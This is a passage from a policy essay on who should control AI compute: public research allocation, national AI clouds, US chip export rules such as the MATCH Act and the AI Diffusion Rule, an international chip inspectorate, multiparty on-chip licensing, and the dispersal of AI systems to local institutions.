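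Officials can also use a consultation to make a decision look more popular than it is, which Frazier calls "participation washing." BIS could convene a board after settling its policy, ask it a narrow question and then cite the board's existence whenever critics complained. Ovadya and colleagues see their levels as a partial defense, because outsiders can compare the power an organization claims to have shared with what it has given up. A legal duty to answer each recommendation in writing before the policy takes effect would help more.

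### How a public research computer allocates time

A government can decide who uses a computer it owns without needing power over other people's computers, whereas licensing controls what private buyers do with their own money.

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest research computers at its Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. The INCITE program allocates about 60 percent of the time on them. Researchers from universities, companies and public laboratories in any country can apply each year. Outside scientists judge the merit of each project, and laboratory staff check whether its software can make good use of such a large machine. Managers of the two computing centers then make the awards. The department allocates part of the remaining time to its own priorities, and the laboratories keep a share for smaller or urgent projects.

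Applicants usually ask for several times the hours available, so the program also rejects good projects. The software test favors experienced teams that already have access to big machines. Free computing time is for research whose results the users will publish, so a company that wants to keep its results secret generally has to pay. Export control rules exclude some foreign researchers. The program lists the successful projects with their leaders and hours, much more than BIS discloses about licenses, but it does not list the projects it refused.

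The same committees would face harder choices if researchers wanted to train leading AI models. A government that owned 10,000 H200 chips and kept them running 90 percent of the time would have about 79 million chip-hours a year (10,000 × 8,760 × 0.9). At 40 percent of full speed, one training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 88 percent of that supply. The committee could approve that run or support hundreds of smaller projects. If it refused the run, the researchers might have no other source of enough compute, so the refusal would have much the same effect as denying them a training license.

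Citizens could take part in allocating public compute more easily than in export licensing, because few of the files are secret. A panel chosen by lot might divide a tenth of the computing time, about 8 million chip-hours, among fields such as medicine, climate and AI safety, and let scientists pick the projects. This would copy Porto Alegre's division of labor, and lay members would not have to assess software.

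Publicly owned compute is still open to political interference. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard in a dispute over campus policy, and a federal judge ruled that September that the freeze was unlawful. An administration could withdraw computing time in the same way. Rules that let officials overturn a scientific award only for published reasons would make this harder.

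### National AI clouds

Public access to compute doesn't always mean public ownership. When the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a national AI research resource in January 2024, companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed some of the computing. Many governments go further and hire companies to run whole national clouds.

Chhimpa (2025) argues in *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy* that national AI clouds combine state authority with corporate technology and escape control by voters. Canada has committed up to 2 billion Canadian dollars to its program, and Britain more than £2 billion. Microsoft and the local company Core42 built and operate Abu Dhabi's government cloud, while Capgemini and Orange run one for regulated industries in France. Chhimpa writes that the contracts often hide who can see the data and who controls the system, and that governments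 that wanted independence from foreign technology may end up dependent on one supplier.

Chhimpa's warning about secret contracts is convincing, because a legislature cannot question terms it hasn't seen. The larger claim, that national clouds are creating a permanent and unelected "techno-bureaucracy," has less support. Chhimpa describes how governments could use these clouds for surveillance but documents no case in which one caused that harm. The argument also treats different systems alike. A cloud that holds health and tax records gives officials power over the whole population, whereas a research computer used for climate simulations mostly gives them power over the scientists who want to use it.

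Chhimpa proposes independent boards of technologists, lawyers, ethicists and civil society representatives, with legal authority to audit these clouds and reject uses that violate basic rights. National legislatures would pass a charter limiting what the government may do with the data. Contracts would let the government take over operations in an emergency and move its data to another supplier. The exit terms may be the most useful of these measures because they don't depend on a board keeping its members. They work only if another supplier has enough chips to take over the service, and few companies do.

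## Sharing control of chips between institutions and countries

A board of Americans chosen by lot would still leave out many of the people bound by American chip rules. A Dutch engineer who repairs chipmaking machines in China and a Malaysian who runs a data center can both face American penalties, but neither can vote for anyone who writes the rules. Their governments can bargain with Washington. Researchers have also proposed giving other countries a role in an international inspection agency, or a key to locks built into the chips. How much these arrangements would share control depends largely on who chooses the people exercising it.

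### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

American export law can apply to goods outside the United States. It covers a foreign-made product if the product falls under the foreign direct product rule, or if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent.

The United States had to persuade other governments to stop sales that its own law did not cover. During Trump's first term, ASML was about to ship one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese customer. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch license lapsed. The United States got the outcome it wanted, but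 the decision belonged to the Dutch government, which was accountable to Dutch voters.

The Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would make the United States less reliant on persuading other countries. The U.S. House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), lowers the threshold for American content to anything above zero percent. It also covers foreign equipment containing a chip that American technology presumably helped to make, and nearly every modern machine contains one.

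### How the AI Diffusion Rule ranked countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have extended American control over chip sales to the whole world by sorting countries into three groups. It would have barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped sales to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the 18 as places that protect technology well and whose technology sectors fit American security and foreign policy interests.

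A country in the middle group could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. The cap doubled if its government signed an agreement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap.

The cap of 50,000 chips per country left room for one serious national project. Running at 40 percent of full speed, that many chips like the H200 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. But the cap was the same regardless of population, so Malta could have had one chip for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000.

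The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies with "verified end user" status had their own chip allowances, separate from their country's. A company approved for use in a single country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the national cap. BIS would have decided which Indian company got that status.

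Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so a data center in Munich could order chips freely while one in Warsaw faced a cap. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The White House pointed to ten months of talks with allies, companies and members of Congress. A government that disliked its ranking could lobby Washington or sign the agreement, but it had no independent forum for its complaint.

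### What the Match Act would require of allies

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the controls to the best of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The MATCH Act would cover most of the rest. It would also restrict repairs. American toolmakers may not service advanced machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

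Under the House committee's text, American agencies would have 90 days to list the equipment and the Chinese fabs that matter most, and would meanwhile ask allies to adopt matching controls. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that every allied supplier country had done so or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then impose American controls on equipment from the named countries. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.

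The Senate version sets a shorter deadline of 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension. But according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Commerce would act only if diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially harm national security. Eastland reports that earlier text would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines. A late change in the version attached to the pending defense bill would instead require them to get American permission, which a Dutch company could need even to repair a Dutch machine.

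The Dutch government calls the bill's reach "unacceptable" and wants to keep deciding on licenses case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports, citing Politico. These governments have commercial interests too. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, and two of its main suppliers are German.

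Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said after the meeting that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." France promised to respond if the law hurt European companies. China called the proposal "technological terrorism," according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

The bill's supporters mainly object to sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, so Šefčovič didn't answer them when he also said that Europe's controls had "no leakage." By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese fabs have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. European critics have a better argument when they point out that Washington let Nvidia sell H200s to China while pressing ASML to stop selling older machines. That argument will weaken if Congress restricts chips in the same defense bill.

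The European ministers took their objections to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. He was right, which shows how little a foreign government can do to hold anyone to account. Its ministers can meet Greer, but the law is written by legislators who answer only to American voters. ASML could not easily go to court either, because the House text keeps ECRA's exemption from most judicial review. The text would expire after five years, though, so Congress would at least have to defend the policy again.

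### A say for foreigners, or only reasons

The all-affected principle would give the Dutch some influence over the Match Act, but they have a better, narrower argument. ASML already obeys export controls made under Dutch law by a government that answers to the Dutch parliament. American controls on the same machines would override the result of that democratic process. Good reasons from the US government would not resolve this objection, because the Dutch may have heard those reasons and reached a different judgment.

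The opposing case is that Americans elect Congress to protect them and could not remove a Dutch minister whose vote left them less safe. Americans also have no vote when the Dutch government licenses the export of a machine that might help arm China, so each country's public is excluded from the other's decisions. A rule that gave influence to everyone affected would also have to include the Chinese public. More than a billion people there have a strong interest in defeating any control meant to keep chips from their country, and if their votes counted equally, no such control would survive. On this view, a state owes foreigners only an honest explanation and consistent treatment.

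The objection about China rules out giving every affected person a vote, but it is much weaker against giving allied governments a part in writing rules that bind their own companies. The United States affects the Dutch when it refuses to sell them American goods, but it claims authority over a Dutch company when it tells the company what it may do with Dutch goods. The Dutch government, which is also democratic, already has authority over that company, so Washington should have to reach agreement with it except in an emergency.

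Governments can agree to share control over exports of chipmaking equipment. In September 2024, after the Netherlands updated its controls, the Dutch government took over licensing for two ASML models from the US government, according to Amuse on X. But reaching agreement takes time, and Chinese fabs used the last few years to stock up.

The Match Act gives allies time to negotiate, but the House text requires their rules to have the "same practical effect" as American ones. Allies could therefore choose the wording of their controls but not how strict they are.

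### An atomic energy agency for chips

Some researchers propose moving part of this power to an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys these proposals and the technology they rely on. One of them, by Haydn Belfield, includes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would promise not to misuse large amounts of compute, and inspectors would check that they complied.

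The agency's first job would be to track advanced chips. It would keep a registry that assigns each chip an ID at the fab and records every transfer until the chip is destroyed, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen facilities could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so the agency would have few fabs to monitor.

Its second job, checking what the chips compute, is much harder. In one proposed method, software on the chips would save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and send a short digital fingerprint of each copy to a server the inspectors trust. The developer would declare how it trained the model. Inspectors would rerun parts of that training, perhaps on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results with the fingerprints. A match would support the declaration without requiring the developer to publish the model.

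The IAEA is a good model for the registry but a poor one for checking computations. Inspectors can judge much of the danger from the amount of enriched uranium, because a bomb needs a certain quantity. They can't do the same by counting chips, because the same ten thousand chips could be used to forecast the weather or design a weapon. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find on a cloth swab years later, but a finished computation leaves nothing similar in the building.

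AI inspections would also face different politics from nuclear ones, because the states with the most to inspect would be the United States and China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes inspections compulsory only for the treaty's other members. An AI agency that exempted the two countries would miss most of the world's largest training runs. To cover those runs, each country would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities it considers vital to its security.

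### Who would appoint, fund and dismiss the inspectors

Proposals for a chip agency are more detailed about hardware than about who would control the agency. The IAEA has a board of 35 countries, with some seats reserved for those with advanced nuclear technology. The board appoints the director general for a four-year term with the approval of all member states. A chip agency that copied this structure would favor countries whose companies design chips, manufacture them or build chipmaking machines. That would help the agency get those countries' cooperation, but people in countries that only buy chips would have less influence over it, just as they have less influence over BIS now.

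Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a special problem because it belongs to neither the United Nations nor the IAEA. IAEA inspectors still visit its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could work for fabs, although Taiwan would have no vote in the body that inspected them.

Members can also exert control less openly, through funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and can threaten to withhold its share. A chip agency could instead collect a fee on each chip at the fab. A $100 fee on five million chips a year would raise $500 million. No single government could then cut off the agency's funding by refusing to pay, but a government that hosted the fabs could still stop the fee from being collected.

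The rules for dismissing a chip agency's head may matter most. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, who led the international chemical weapons inspectorate. Member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. A chip agency would need a rule that its head can be dismissed only for listed kinds of misconduct, and only after an independent tribunal has heard the case.

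An industry-funded body would have a similar weakness. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the cofounder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for advanced AI models, based on the self-regulator that Wall Street firms pay for. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Although Facebook's Oversight Board received more than $200 million, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. A company that paid for chip inspections would have similar power over the inspectors unless a statute or treaty defined what they may review.

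### Licenses and signatures on the chip

States that don't trust an inspectorate to act in time might want to approve large computations before they start. Sastry and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could allow this.

The first is a renewable digital license. A small extra processor on the chip would hold a certificate carrying a regulator's cryptographic signature. The regulator would renew the certificate periodically, perhaps through the chip's manufacturer. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The regulator could also change the permitted uses with a software update, so it would keep power over the chip long after the sale.

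The second mechanism, multiparty control, divides that power. The chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed the request with their own secret keys. These parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Each would need to know enough about the run to judge its risk, and some of that information would be commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might one day confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest. They consider multiparty control speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

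A proposed precedent for sharing control of chips is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until authorized people unlock it. Its use shows that states will accept technical limits on their most dangerous equipment. But the United States first fitted these locks in the early 1960s to weapons stationed with its European allies, so that allied troops could not use them without American permission. The locks resemble a chip license controlled by Washington more than shared control. A closer precedent is the Thor missile, which Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key before launch.

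One recent hardware design, by the engineer James Petrie, would scatter thousands of tiny locks across a chip, each checking the license separately. A lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A second design, by Petrie and colleagues, would put a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it would count operations and enforce rules. A group of governments could issue the processor's operating licenses by majority or unanimous vote.

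| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Count chips and examine facilities | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner and location from fab to destruction | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Operation counter on the chip | Measure how much computation a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Proof of training | Confirm that a training run matches its declaration | Needs research |
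| Renewable license | Slow or stop a chip when permission expires | Needs research, though current chips contain some of the parts |
| Multiparty approval | Start a large run only after several parties sign | Speculative; no prototype |

The H100 can use its built-in secret key to prove to an outsider that its software is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But nobody has built a system in which several governments must sign before a cluster will start. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, chips with these controls would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Most chips sold before then would lack them, so a treaty signed today would have to rely on inspectors and records.

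### How many signatures to require

Voting rules decide which mistakes a multiparty system makes. Suppose five parties judge each proposed training run, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If any three signatures are enough, a dangerous run gets through when at least three parties make a mistake together:

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If five parties review each run and each independently makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, requiring three signatures lets through about 0.9 percent of dangerous runs and blocks the same share of safe ones. Requiring all five signatures lets through only one dangerous run in 100,000, but it blocks about 41 percent of safe runs (1 − 0.9⁵), because a single mistaken refusal is enough to block a run.

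| Signatures required | Chance of approving a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The right rule depends on how harmful it would be to block a safe run or allow a dangerous one. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, requiring five signatures instead of three blocks about 400 more safe runs and stops less than a tenth of one dangerous run. That is roughly 4,600 safe runs blocked for each dangerous one stopped, which might be worth it if a dangerous run could kill millions of people, but hardly for a lesser harm.

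These errors add up when licenses must be renewed repeatedly. If five parties voted every month on whether a cluster could keep running, and their mistakes were independent from month to month, even the three-of-five rule would have about a 10 percent chance of wrongly shutting down a harmless cluster within a year. Requiring all five to approve would make a wrongful shutdown almost certain. It would therefore be safer to require signatures for starting very large runs than for keeping ordinary chips switched on.

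A system also needs a rule for what happens when a party doesn't respond, which Ansari lists among the unsettled questions. In export licensing, BIS treats a department's silence as no objection. For a dangerous training run, it makes more sense to treat silence as an objection, although any party whose signature was essential could then block a run by not answering.

These figures assume that the parties decide independently. If one government appoints all five and tells them how to vote, they act as one party, and both error rates return to 10 percent whether the rule requires three signatures or five. Even if the five follow a common instruction only half the time and judge for themselves otherwise, the three-of-five rule approves a dangerous run in about 5.4 percent of cases. Requiring all five signatures lowers this only to 5 percent, compared with 0.001 percent for independent parties.

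If a government wanted its own dangerous project to go ahead, its five appointees would approve it every time, not just by occasional random error, and the record would show five signatures. The power to dismiss members can have the same effect as the power to appoint them, as the removals from the American privacy board suggest.

Spreading the appointments among rival governments would give China a reason to refuse every large American training run, and the United States a reason to refuse every Chinese one, however safe the run was. If both had to sign, neither country could train a leading model without the other's consent. Sastry and colleagues recognize that sharing control can "concentrate enormous power" in each party with a veto. Requiring only three of five signatures avoids the single veto but lets three allies approve their own runs and block everyone else's. As a partial remedy,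 governments could appoint no more than two of the five signatories, and technical auditors with long terms could fill the other seats. Even then, all five might rely on the same report from the developer and make the same mistake.

### Spreading compute instead of sharing one switch

If any shared switch for controlling chips could be captured, it may be safer not to build one. Stanger, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues for dispersing AI among many local institutions. A few companies now train the leading models, own the infrastructure and can change the terms of use on their own. Stanger considers this arrangement authoritarian in structure, even if the people in charge mean well.

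Under Stanger's plan, a public library or union local would run a small AI system for its own community. The institution's board would set the rules and limit the system's computing power, and the system would shut down on a fixed date unless the board renewed it. Users could take their data and history to another provider. The United States' roughly 9,000 public library systems, with 17,000 branches and other outlets, already share catalogs without one company controlling the network. Stanger estimates that a full national federation would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years.

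Small systems are already technically possible: in May 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and can run a model with 120 billion parameters. Dispersal also protects people from government capture in a way that voting rules can't. If a government captured one library's board, thousands of other libraries would keep running their own systems, but if it captured three of the five signatories, it would control every licensed chip. Communities in other countries could also run their own systems without waiting for a seat on someone else's board.

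But dispersal adds small computers without removing the large ones. If every library outlet had one of the new laptop chips, together they would have less computing power than the 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon had announced by early 2024. A company or government with a far larger cluster could still train a model that helps people make a pathogen, and the libraries could do nothing to stop it, however responsibly they used their own chips.

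Stanger partly accepts this, and would require people to prove their identity and location before using the most dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to decide which capabilities those are and who may use them, so an otherwise dispersed system would still have central control over access to them.

Dispersal and multiparty control therefore suit different amounts of compute. Requiring a foreign signature for a library's AI system would be an abuse. But if the technology worked, requiring several independent approvals would be better than letting one government decide on the few training runs that could cause a catastrophe. Stanger's institutions might help appoint the signatories, since one chosen by a federation of libraries would not owe its position to the White House or Nvidia, though it would still need its own experts to understand what it was signing.
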